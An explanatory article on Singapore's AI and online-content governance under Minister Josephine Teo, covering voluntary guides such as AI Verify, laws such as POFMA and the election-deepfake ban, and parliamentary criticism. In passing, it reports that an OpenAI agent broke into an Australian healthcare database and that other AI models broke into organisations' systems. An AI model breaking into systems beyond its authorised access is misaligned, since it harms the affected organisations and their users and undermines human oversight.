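# Criticisms of Singapore's AI governance under Josephine Teo, and the government's replies

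## What has Singapore put in place, and which parts are law?

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, is responsible for digital policy, cybersecurity and the rules on online content. During her time in office, Singapore has asked companies that build or use AI to follow voluntary guides, and has applied binding law to certain kinds of online content, including deepfakes of election candidates. Some critics object that nothing compels companies to follow the guides, while others say the content laws give officials too much power over what people may publish.

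### The ministry and its agency

Teo took the post on 15 May 2021, after three years as Minister for Manpower. Its title was then Minister for Communications and Information, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*. The government renamed the ministry on 8 July 2024, so official documents use the initials MCI before that date and MDDI from then on. According to MLex's *Singapore's communications ministry to become digital development ministry to reflect broader scope* (2024), Teo said the ministry was renamed because its portfolio now included cybersecurity, data protection, digital infrastructure and online content.

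The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the MDDI agency that appears most often in the disputes, publishes the voluntary AI guides. The law firm White & Case noted in 2024 that Singapore has no designated AI regulator, and IMDA oversees responsible use of AI mainly through those guides. But IMDA also regulates media, where it can impose penalties. *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (Koh, 2026) describes a 2022 change to the Broadcasting Act that lets IMDA order social media platforms to take down posts advocating suicide, terrorism or child sexual exploitation, among other things. A platform that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million or have its service blocked in Singapore.

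Teo controls only part of this policy. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has chaired a National AI Council since February 2026, according to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). The police powers against online crime belong to the Ministry of Home Affairs, where Teo was Second Minister (a deputy to the main minister) until May 2025, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*.

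### The instruments

Two of the instruments critics discuss most predate Teo's tenure. IMDA launched the Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for organisations that use AI, in 2019 and revised it in 2020. In 2019, Parliament also passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which lets ministers act against statements they find false.

At the World Economic Forum in May 2022, Teo launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own AI systems. In *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022), a page from the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), she describes it as something that "businesses can self-assess voluntarily". New editions of the Model Framework followed for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).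 Parliament later passed three binding laws: the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA), the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act (ELIONA) and the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (OSRA).

| Instrument | Date | Target | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Framework | 2019, revised 2020; generative AI edition 2024; agentic AI edition January 2026 | Organisations that build or use AI | No | Nobody; IMDA publishes it |
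| AI Verify | Pilot from May 2022 | Companies that choose to test their own AI systems | No | Nobody; the AI Verify Foundation looks after the toolkit |
| POFMA | 2019 | False statements of fact | Yes | Ministers, through an office in IMDA |
| OCHA | 2023 | Online activity with a link to listed crimes, including scams | Yes | Police and other officials under the Ministry of Home Affairs |
| ELIONA | Passed October 2024, in force January 2025 | Realistic manipulated content about candidates during elections | Yes | The Returning Officer, who runs the election |
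| OSRA | Passed November 2025; commission open since 29 June 2026 | 13 kinds of online harm to individuals | Yes | The Online Safety Commission, and courts where victims sue |

The government may still want companies to comply with a measure marked "no" in the fourth column. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) classes the Model Framework as "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences businesses to comply without making formal rules. According to the paper, this is partly to let regulators learn how the technology works before they decide what any rules should contain. Lim How Khang, a law academic at Singapore Management University, adds in *Assurance as Infrastructure* (August 2026) that such guides could become requirements in practice if government buyers, insurers or business customers start to insist on them. That would be commercial pressure,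 though, and it would reach only companies that need those customers.

### No general AI statute

Singapore has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act, a general AI statute. The Act covers AI systems across the whole economy, sorts them by risk, bans some uses and will require high-risk systems to keep activity logs from late 2027 (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). Allen and colleagues saw no sign in January 2025 that a similar law was coming in Singapore, and Lim wrote in August 2026 that the government had no immediate plans for one.

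That was still the position at the start of December 2026. CNA's *Introduction of Government Bills* (2026) lists four bills for 8 September. The closest to the subject is a Digital Infrastructure Bill, which is not a general AI law. CNA's bulletins for 6 October and 3 November list no bills on AI. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a junior minister at MDDI, answered a call in Parliament for a national registry of AI agents. Lau spoke of industry standards and of assessing whether one "may eventually be needed", in the words of AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), but announced no legislation.

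Teo's own statements have gone somewhat further. In September 2026 she compared AI with civil aviation, which depends on hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations, and wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". She added that the safeguards were still taking shape, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Three weeks later CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tougher protection for the riskiest applications. These remarks make it harder to describe Teo as opposed to regulation in principle, although no bill has followed yet.

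The ministry usually responds to the lack of an AI statute by saying that other laws already apply. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many AI risks fall under broad legislation, and named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. It also pointed to guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal sector. In May 2026 MDDI added that courts can apply ordinary contract law and tort law, which lets people sue for harm. In July 2026, however, the ministry still called the Workplace Fairness Act "upcoming", nine months after citing it among the laws that cover AI risks.

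Lim makes a better case for the existing laws by looking at enforcement. Police issued their first OCHA directive to Meta in September 2025, over impersonation scams, and by early 2026 the authorities had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. Lim also cites S$1 million in penalties over a data breach at the health group SingHealth and S$27.45 million that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, collected from nine institutions in July 2025. These penalties are evidence that Singapore's regulators use their powers, but neither case involved AI, so it remains unclear how well the same powers would fit a harm caused by an AI system.

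White & Case's *AI Watch* says that no Singapore law directly regulates AI, which is accurate for how companies build and run AI systems but less so for what people do with them. ELIONA, which began as a bill in September 2024, contained the first express mention of artificial intelligence in Singapore's laws, according to Legal 500. A 2025 criminal law amendment then addressed wholly synthetic images of a person and AI-generated child abuse material.

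In July 2026, Alex Yeo, a member of parliament (MP) from the governing party, asked when the government thinks a new law is justified. MDDI (2026) replied that it depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm may follow and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The government will act if those measures fall short "and a suitable response can be designed". The ministry gave ELIONA as its example. Teo had described much the same method in 2022, comparing laws to building blocks that a government puts in place as they become available. Yeo had asked for thresholds, but MDDI listed factors to weigh and gave no level of risk at which a rule would have to replace a voluntary guide.

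### How a direction works

The binding laws in the table rely heavily on directions, which are orders from an official to someone who can act on a piece of online content. Depending on the Act, the recipient may be the person who posted the content, a group administrator, a platform, an app store or an internet provider.

The official must first conclude that the content meets the condition in the Act. Under OCHA, Koh explains, the usual condition is a reasonable suspicion that an online activity is linked to a listed offence. For scams and malicious cyber activity, suspicion that someone is preparing an offence is enough. The official then orders a specific step, such as removing a post, restricting an account, hiding content from users in Singapore or publishing a correction or reply. A recipient who does not comply commits an offence. On 9 September 2026, Parliament voted to increase the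 maximum fine under OCHA from S$1 million to S$10 million, Sun (2026) reported in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*.

Officials can issue a direction without a judge's prior approval, and any argument about whether they were right takes place after the post comes down or the correction goes up. This speed is the main attraction for victims of stalking or scams, but it worries people who publish political comment, because a post may lose most of its value in the days before anyone reviews the order.

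POFMA works the same way, with a minister as the official. Any minister may issue a direction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers a direction to be in the public interest. The Act does not cover opinions. The mildest order is a correction direction, which leaves the original post up but requires a notice alongside it saying that it contains a falsehood. Ministers can also order the author to take a statement down, or order a platform to disable access to it. The POFMA Office, which sends out the directions, is part of IMDA, so an agency of Teo's ministry handles the orders even when another minister made the decision.

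### Appeal and judicial review

Someone who disagrees with a direction they have received may be able to challenge it in two ways, and the difference between them matters in most of the arguments about speech. In an appeal on the merits, the court or tribunal considers whether the decision was correct, and can reverse the order if it finds that the official misjudged the post. In judicial review, a court considers whether the decision was lawful, which means checking that the official had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure and stayed within the bounds of reason. A court can therefore find a decision lawful even if the judge would have decided differently.

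POFMA allows a limited appeal. The recipient of a direction must first ask the minister to vary or cancel it, and may go to the High Court if the minister refuses. The court can set the direction aside if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. The minister's view of the public interest is not a ground of appeal, so a publisher who wants to contest it has to use judicial review. The direction normally stays in force in the meantime.

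### Questions in Parliament

Much of the criticism of Teo's policies comes in parliamentary questions, and most of the official replies come in the answers. MPs can request an oral or a written answer from a minister, and can ask supplementary questions after an oral one. If time runs out, the remaining oral questions get written answers, which usually end the exchange. In October 2025, Andre Low of the Workers' Party, the main opposition party, got a written answer for this reason when he asked for the government's specific plan to regulate agentic AI. A year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database, Teo again answered oral questions in writing, but MPs could follow up the next day with Tan Kiat How, a junior minister at MDDI.

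The two exchanges show that a parliamentary question obliges a minister to state a position, but the minister can answer a narrower question than the one asked. In 2025 the ministry told Low that it was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous systems. In 2026 Tan Kiat How said the same in almost the same words, according to Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Between the two replies, in January 2026, the ministry released the agentic edition of the Model Framework, but that edition is voluntary, and Low had asked about regulation.

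The opposition also cannot force a vote that it might win. Teo's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and took 87 of the 97 elected seats at the general election of May 2025. Its bills pass, and they can pass quickly, as ELIONA did in about five weeks. Allen and colleagues treat this speed as an important difference between Singapore and countries where new laws are slower and more contested. It makes waiting to legislate less risky, because the government can step in soon after a voluntary guide fails. The same majority means that an MP who thinks a speech law is too broad can put an objection on the record but cannot change a clause unless the government agrees.

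## Can voluntary frameworks such as AI Verify hold companies to account?

A company that uses AI Verify chooses which of its AI systems to test, runs the tests itself and decides who reads the results. The report may help a customer who wants evidence about a product, but it gives regulators no new power over the company. MPs have asked since 2023 whether any of this will become mandatory. The ministry has told them what it would consider, but has not said what would lead it to impose a requirement.

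### What the guides recommend

The original Model Framework has two principles, that organisations' use of AI to make decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that their AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, the guide turns these into advice on internal governance, human involvement, the handling of data and models, and communication with the people affected. For human involvement, the guide says companies should decide how closely a person supervises an AI decision by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

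The generative AI edition covers nine topics, including incident reporting, security and content provenance (tracing where a text, image or recording came from). Allen and colleagues explain that, under its transparency advice, developers would disclose information about their models in a standard format, with more disclosure for riskier models. The edition also raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would compensate people harmed by AI without making them prove that anyone was careless.

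Teo announced the agentic edition in Davos on 22 January 2026. It covers risks such as unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*. It recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, so a coding assistant might have no access to web search. Organisations should also tell users what an agent can do and which data it can access, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Teo conceded that the guide was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like", but thought it better to state some expectations than none, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

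### What a company does with AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which lists what to check, and a software toolkit, which runs some of the checks. The framework covers 11 principles. In the pilot version that the Future of Privacy Forum described, companies could check eight of them.

| Method in the pilot version | Principles |
|---|---|
| Software tests and process checks | Explainability, robustness, fairness |
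| Process checks only | Transparency, repeatability, safety, accountability, human agency and oversight |
| No check available yet | Security, data governance, inclusive growth and well-being |

Suppose a company wants to test a model that sorts job applications. To check fairness, the company names the attributes it regards as sensitive, such as age or sex, and uses the toolkit's decision tree to choose a suitable measure of fairness. The software then compares the model's output with the correct answers in the test data and looks for bias linked to those attributes. To check explainability, it calculates how much each feature of an application contributed to the result. To check robustness, it gives the model unexpected inputs and tests whether the model still performs as it should.

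In a process check, a company reviews its own documents. For human oversight, it looks for evidence that it has defined when a person can take control. For safety, it looks for a risk assessment and a record of what it did about the known risks. The final report lists which required documents exist, so a thin risk assessment and a thorough one may look much the same in it.

The company does all this on its own computers, so it doesn't have to reveal its code or training data to outsiders. The toolkit then produces a summary report for the system's developers and owners, who can show it to customers, employees or anyone else they want to reassure. The procedure doesn't require them to show it to a regulator.

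A poor result on AI Verify has no set consequences. The pilot version had no pass marks because AI systems and testing methods were changing quickly, although IMDA planned to add thresholds as it learned more. A company with a bad report can fix the model, release it anyway or keep the report private. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that using the tool "does not guarantee that tested AI systems are free from risks or biases", or that they are completely safe or ethical.

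### What critics object to

The most basic objection is that companies have no duty to test. Allen and colleagues write that the lack of strict regulation "raises questions about long-term accountability", particularly as generative AI adds privacy risks and new sources of misinformation. They suggest that a more enforceable structure could keep the technology in line with ethical standards. But they do not ask for a copy of the EU's AI Act, and they describe hard legislation on AI as probably the most difficult kind of regulation to get right.

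Harjani (2021), a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argued earlier for binding rules on commercial grounds. Harjani warned that a public backlash could turn people against a whole class of AI technologies and set back Singapore's ambition to be a testing ground for them. On this view, robust safety regulation protects the industry, whereas ministers usually say that light regulation helps it.

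A duty to test would also need some penalty for breaching it. In *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a Fall 2025 response in Issues in Science and Technology, the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law argues that Singapore may need to reconsider how much latitude it gives technology firms. The director suggests a "sector-based 'hardening' of regulation" as companies deploy AI at industrial scale. Allen held the same post in January 2025, so this response and *Governing intelligence* may well reflect one scholar's thinking. The proposal is quite modest because it would make rules binding where the stakes are high and could leave the general guides as they are.

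Even if the law required testing, companies would still be assessing their own systems, which is a separate problem. Allen and colleagues remark that "one is tempted to say 'audit'" of AI Verify, but an audit normally involves someone independent. They also summarise a 2024 comparison of six approaches to generative AI by Luna and colleagues, who found that Singapore's was strong on model testing and the only one to deal fully with toxic output, but covered audit procedures only to a limited degree. Confidentiality is a reasonable argument for self-testing, although an outside tester could sign a confidentiality agreement. Singapore has moved some way towards outside testing with its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which, Lim explains, pairs specialist testers with companies that are deploying AI. The sandbox does not oblige a reluctant company to accept outside testers.

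Critics also question how much influence industry has over the guides. Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to look after the toolkit, and Allen and colleagues expected its industry partners to become more active over time. The foundation then worked with IMDA on the generative AI edition, so companies helped write advice addressed to companies. The Issues in Science and Technology response raises a general concern about this kind of arrangement, describing soft regulation as "not neutrality" but a strategic decision to leave the building of infrastructure mainly to market actors. However, developers know things about their systems that officials need to learn, and the objection would be much stronger if either critique identified a passage that companies had weakened.

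The last objection concerns people who suffer harm. Luna and colleagues found a significant gap in how Singapore's approach protects users' rights and control. Allen and colleagues note that Singapore also has no product liability law, so a claimant has to rely on tort, contract or statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. In May 2026 Cai Yinzhou, an MP from the governing party, asked what happens when a language model causes serious harm even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Such a case is difficult to bring under the tort of negligence, because the claimant must usually show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Cai asked about strict liability, which would remove that requirement. MDDI accepted that some risk may remain despite reasonable safeguards, and said it would study whether there were gaps in accountability.

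### How many companies take part?

MCI (2023) told Parliament that DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft had adopted the Model Framework, and that AI Verify had "attracted the interest of over 50 companies". The list of adopters suggests that large firms found the framework worth using, or at least worth endorsing. But a company interested in AI Verify may never run a test, and the figure doesn't show how many systems companies tested, what they found or whether they changed anything as a result.

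Companies that volunteer for testing are probably more careful than average. Even with better figures, a long list of participants would be weak evidence about the companies that stayed away, which are the ones a mandatory rule would affect most.

### When will this become mandatory?

In April 2023 He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party asked whether the government was reviewing its approach to AI regulation, which areas it would regulate first and when. MCI replied that it would keep reviewing the technology and the effectiveness of its approach. It named no priority area for regulation and gave no date, though it promised advisory guidelines on personal data in AI systems within the year. Three months later MCI (2023) explained its reluctance in a reply to another MP, Tin Pei Ling. It said AI has so many uses that the government could not take a "one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every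 risk.

In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, also of the Workers' Party, asked what would trigger a change from the voluntary agentic framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger. It said that uses of agentic AI and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor deployments, consult and adjust the framework. She also asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability without explicit disclosure requirements. The ministry answered that organisations should have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions and should tell users when they are dealing with an agent. Both are recommendations in the same voluntary framework.

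MDDI gave its fullest reply to Alex Yeo's question in July, naming the three factors described earlier but setting no threshold. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about employment. MDDI did not say whether it would. It explained that it likes to begin with guidelines, which "may not be for compliance at the outset", because they give regulators feedback for later policy. This presents voluntary guidance as a possible step towards a rule.

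The next two replies added little. In August Cai asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy autonomous agents, and whether requirements would become mandatory where the consequences are serious. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on governance and referred Cai to the answer it had given Yeo. In September Cassandra Lee asked about IMDA's new Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots, under which organisations explain a chatbot's capabilities, limitations and safeguards, and whether the government might make such disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline", listed the same three factors and again cited the July reply.

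Yeo, Cai and Cassandra Lee all belong to the governing party, so the criticism does not come only from the opposition. The ministry has good reason to avoid a numerical threshold while the technology is changing quickly. But it could name an event that would start a formal review, such as a serious incident in a sector where companies had ignored the guidance. Without a named event, MPs cannot tell whether the conditions for a binding rule are close to being met.

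### The case for waiting

The ministry responds that existing laws already cover many harms, that sector regulators can deal with others, and that new rules should follow evidence. Lim adds that a small country's statutes alone cannot change how companies abroad build the most advanced models. Waiting also lets companies design for requirements they can test, instead of guessing what a new law will demand. Allen and colleagues say that Singapore imports much of its technology, and that a softer approach also helps it avoid rules that clash with those of the United States, the EU or China.

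Sector regulators have been fairly active. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial institutions, and is working with banks and AI firms on a system to check an AI agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, AsiaOne reported. The Health Sciences Authority lets selected public healthcare institutions develop medical AI software without the usual licensing and registration. In return, Lim explains, they accept conditions including supervision by clinicians and notice before deployment. This part of the ministry's case is convincing for banks and hospitals, because these regulators know their industries well and have real powers.

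The government says it needs evidence before making a rule, but it may lack that evidence if companies do not have to report failures. This problem came up in Parliament in October 2026. OpenAI did not discover June's Australian healthcare breach until August, and alerted the authorities there only weeks later. Alex Yam, another MP, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify Singapore's authorities of such incidents. Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, and that the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). He also pointed out that Singapore must defend its own systems because attackers will not announce themselves, but Yam had asked about developers.

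### An applicant whom an AI agent wrongly rejects

To judge the reliance on existing law, suppose an employer uses an AI agent to screen job applications, and the agent rejects a qualified person because it misread their degree.

MDDI told Yeo that employers who use AI must still meet the Workplace Fairness Act's requirements for fair and merit-based employment. Once in force, the Act seems most useful to applicants whom the agent marked down because of a characteristic such as age or sex. It is less clear whether the Act would help if the agent misread a single application. That applicant was not judged fairly on merit, but the employer might reply that its hiring practices were fair and the software made a mistake.

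Data protection law could help in some cases. The Personal Data Protection Act governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to keep data accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. That requirement would apply if the agent used an incorrect record, but it is a weaker basis for complaining that the agent drew a bad conclusion from a correct one.

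A rejected applicant could also, in principle, sue in contract or tort. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, agrees with the ministry that existing liability principles apply when AI causes harm. But an applicant usually has no contract yet with the employer, and none with the company that supplied the agent. The employer may have a claim against the supplier if the agent did not work as promised, but that would not compensate the applicant. In tort, the applicant would have to persuade a court that the employer owed them a duty of care in screening applications, that it was careless, and that they would probably have got the job otherwise.

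The applicant may also never learn that an agent made the decision. The agentic framework's advice on disclosure and human review would help, but the employer can ignore it. So existing law offers a plausible remedy for discrimination and perhaps for bad data, but probably not for an ordinary mistake.

A voluntary approach works better where a statute already covers the harm, whatever tool caused it. Tan Kiat How told Parliament about an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. Such a leak is a familiar data protection issue, and it makes little difference that AI wrote the script.

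### How far has Teo moved?

Teo has become more open to binding rules, at least in her statements about the future. In October 2025 she argued that AI systems need testing and accountability before deployment at scale, "because it may be too late to address the risks by then" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*). She cited scams and online harms as areas where governments had suffered for acting late. This argument is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for evidence. In July 2026 she described the risks of AI agents as "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

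Teo compared AI with civil aviation in September, after several AI companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and during a debate about slowing AI development. She argued that passengers and crew board a plane because they trust manufacturers, airlines and airports to follow safety standards consistently. She then listed Singapore's efforts as AI Verify, the Model Framework and the national AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but none of the tools Teo listed would let an official stop a company from deploying an unsafe AI system, so her comparison describes a goal that Singapore's current guides are still far from meeting.

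On 2 October Teo went a little further and said that the leading AI companies' safeguards were important but insufficient. Chee (2026) reported in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* that she said this because malicious users can run freely downloadable models without those safeguards. She also said that testing would provide the evidence for "the limits to set for AI systems", which implies at least that someone will set limits.

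Singapore has been bolder abroad. In late September it joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan then proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, arguing that it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions to set standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 28 October Prime Minister Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that other countries and companies could learn from failures (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). International rules suit a small country that depends on foreign models, but they take time to negotiate. In the meantime, Singapore could require companies to report incidents at home.

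The latest domestic steps are still mostly technical. AsiaOne reported in November that IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and other companies to find out whether the internet's domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could help identify AI agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them. A registry covering private companies remains only a possibility.

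## Does the ban on election deepfakes restrict legitimate speech?

Unlike the AI guides, which companies are free to ignore, ELIONA binds anyone who posts about a candidate during an election. The ban covers realistic fakes even if the maker labels them or the candidate approves them, so it restricts some speech that would deceive few or no voters. How much speech it restricts depends largely on how the Returning Officer interprets one phrase in the law about what the public would believe.

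### What the Act bans

ELIONA added the ban to the laws on parliamentary and presidential elections. Under section 61MA of Elections Department Singapore's *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954*, it is an offence to publish content that meets four conditions:

1. It is online election advertising, meaning material that people could reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a candidate or party.
2. Someone generated or altered it, at least partly, by digital means.
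3. It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
4. It is realistic enough that some members of the general public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.

Teo explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) that the second condition covers Photoshop, dubbing and splicing as well as AI. The third condition can cover quite small changes. One illustration in the Act is a video that adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. Teo said the ban does not cover beauty filters and lighting adjustments because they do not misrepresent what anyone said or did. The ban applies whether a fake flatters or damages the candidate.

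The ban runs from the writ of election, which formally starts an election, to the close of polling. Before nomination day, it protects only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. After that, it protects every nominated candidate. The ban does not cover private messages, but Teo said that large WhatsApp or Telegram groups that anyone can join do not count as private.

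### From complaint to removal

A candidate who finds a fake can send the Returning Officer an online request and a declaration that they did not say or do what it shows. Officials then check whether someone has manipulated the content. One of their tools, AlchemiX, compares the voice in a suspect video with a real recording of the speaker, as Teo described in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024). Other people can report a fake too, but officials will normally ask the depicted candidate for a declaration. They can act without one in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

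If the Returning Officer reasonably believes that someone has committed the offence, the officer can direct the person responsible, a platform or an internet provider to remove the content or block it in Singapore. Teo expects recipients to respond within hours.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Publishing banned content | S$1,000 fine, 12 months' jail, or both |
| A social media service failing to comply with a direction | S$1 million fine |
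| Anyone else failing to comply with a direction | S$1,000 fine, 12 months' jail, or both |
| A candidate knowingly making a false declaration | S$2,000 fine, a bar on election and possible loss of the seat |

A person who shares a fake has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was false.

The MPs Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim, of the governing party, and He Ting Ru, of the Workers' Party, asked what happens if officials wrongly order content to be taken down. Teo answered that the recipient of the order can send evidence to the Returning Officer and, if that fails, apply for judicial review. This is a weaker remedy than the limited appeal to the High Court under POFMA. It may also come too late, since the official campaign in 2025 lasted only nine days.

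The penalty for a false declaration is probably a better safeguard, since a candidate who tries to suppress a genuine but embarrassing recording risks losing their seat. But it doesn't protect a joke that officials wrongly judge to be realistic if the candidate's declaration is true.

### A satirical video with a label

Suppose a comedian uses AI to make a video in which a candidate stands at a familiar rally site and promises to tax school lunches to pay for a bigger office. The face and voice are accurate, and a caption throughout reads "AI-made satire". The video meets the second and third conditions. It probably meets the first as well, because people could reasonably regard a sketch mocking a candidate mid-campaign as intended to harm the candidate's chances. So its legality depends on the fourth condition.

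Zhulkarnain, Louis Ng and Yip Hon Weng asked how the law would treat satire or memes. Teo replied that most of them show caricatures, and that "a reasonable person will be able to distinguish fact from fiction". When asked about labels, she said they do not automatically exempt content, because viewers may miss a label and other users may remove it before sharing the video.

Her assurance on satire does not fit the Act well. She described what a reasonable person would conclude, but the condition is met even if only some members of the public would reasonably believe the video. The word "reasonably" should exclude people who would believe almost anything. But in her opening speech, Teo illustrated the test with AI scams in which the Prime Minister gives investment advice. She said that many MPs did not find these credible, but that some of their residents fell for them. She later said that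 Singapore should not accept any segment of voters, "no matter how small", voting on a false representation. If officials apply the test this way, the comedian's video could well be illegal, even though most viewers would take it as a joke.

The label is the comedian's best argument. The fourth condition depends on what people would believe if they saw or heard the content, and it would hardly be reasonable to believe a video captioned as satire throughout. Teo's answer allows this argument, since she ruled out only an automatic exemption. But her reasons suggest that officials may judge the video as it would look with the caption cropped out, which would make the comedian responsible for someone else's edit. It would be fairer to judge the original with its caption and treat the cropped copy as a separate offence by whoever posted it.

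Teo's assurance is therefore reliable for cartoons and obvious jokes, but not for realistic parody. The Act contains no exception for satire, although The Online Citizen's *Singapore passes law banning false digital depictions of election candidates* (2024) listed satire and memes among the Act's exceptions. Ministers could add a satire exception without another Act, because they can use regulations to exclude further kinds of content from the ban.

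### Videos that a candidate has approved

Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party asked about AI videos in which a candidate delivers a script that they have approved. He was concerned about opposition parties, which have less money than the People's Action Party. According to The Online Citizen, Teo replied that the Act would still ban such a video because the candidate "did not actually stand in front of a camera" and speak the words.

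The ban most clearly restricts legitimate speech when it covers a deepfake that the candidate has approved and that accurately presents the candidate's views. Teo's reason for including such videos was that the Act should leave no room for misunderstanding, and a simple rule does help officials who have to decide within hours. Approved deepfakes can also mislead voters. He Ting Ru pointed out that candidates in India had used them to appear to speak languages they did not know, which gives a false impression of the candidate even if the script is accurate. An exception for approved videos with a prominent label would deal with most of that risk. However, the ban may be only a modest burden on smaller parties, because a candidate can film a short speech on a phone.

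### Who wanted a wider ban?

Parliament supported the bill unanimously, and the opposition had raised the problem of election deepfakes first. In May 2024, in reply to a question about deepfakes released just before polling day, the government advised candidates to clarify the matter publicly and noted that POFMA might apply, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024). Teo presented ELIONA as the recourse that He Ting Ru had asked for.

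Several MPs wanted the ban to go further. Zhulkarnain and Vikram Nair asked why it did not cover fakes of influential people endorsing a candidate, and Joan Pereira raised AI-generated podcasts about a candidate's past. Teo replied that officials would struggle to decide who is influential enough to protect. Yip and He Ting Ru suggested that the ban last longer. Teo shared their concern but said the ban cannot start a fixed number of days before an election, because nobody knows the polling date until the government issues the writ.

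Singapore's ban is narrower than the two foreign laws Teo compared it with. South Korea bans all campaign videos with AI-generated content for 90 days before an election, with penalties of up to seven years in jail or a fine of almost S$50,000. Its election commission had taken down 388 deepfakes by October 2024. Brazil bans synthetic propaganda that helps or harms a candidate, and can remove an offender from the race or from office. Teo's government considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes but decided against it because she saw nothing wrong with, for example, using AI to improve the background of a campaign video. That is a good answer to anyone who says Singapore chose the harshest option, but the narrower ban still covers the comedian's video.

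### Who decides?

Yip and other MPs asked for assurances that officials would treat all parties alike. Teo replied that the same definitions, dates and thresholds apply to every candidate, and that officials do not consider whom a fake favours. The Elections Department would also tell the public about any directions issued.

Four days after the bill passed, Bryan Lim Boon Heng, vice-chairman of the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, questioned whether the government would apply the law equally. He argued that elections "will never be free and fair" while the Elections Department is under the Prime Minister's Office, according to The Online Citizen's *SDP vice-chairman raises concerns over election advertising law amid upcoming elections* (2024). The Prime Minister also appoints the Returning Officer, as International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025* notes. Teo's reply about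 neutral criteria does not answer this objection, because the fourth condition requires judgement from a Returning Officer appointed by the leader of one of the competing parties. Nobody had used ELIONA yet, so Bryan Lim could not point to a biased decision under it. Publishing the directions would only partly remedy the lack of independence he objected to.

Free-speech advocates make a broader version of this criticism. Freedom House's *Singapore* gives the country 53 out of 100 for internet freedom, and one point out of four on whether restrictions are transparent, proportionate and open to independent appeal. It objects to "an array of laws" that let the authorities remove content, but does not mention ELIONA. He Ting Ru (2024) also raised the concern in Parliament, although she supported the bill. Her speech, *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, cites a warning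 by the researcher Orben that panic about technology can encourage quick fixes that "centralise control over truth".

### The exemption for news

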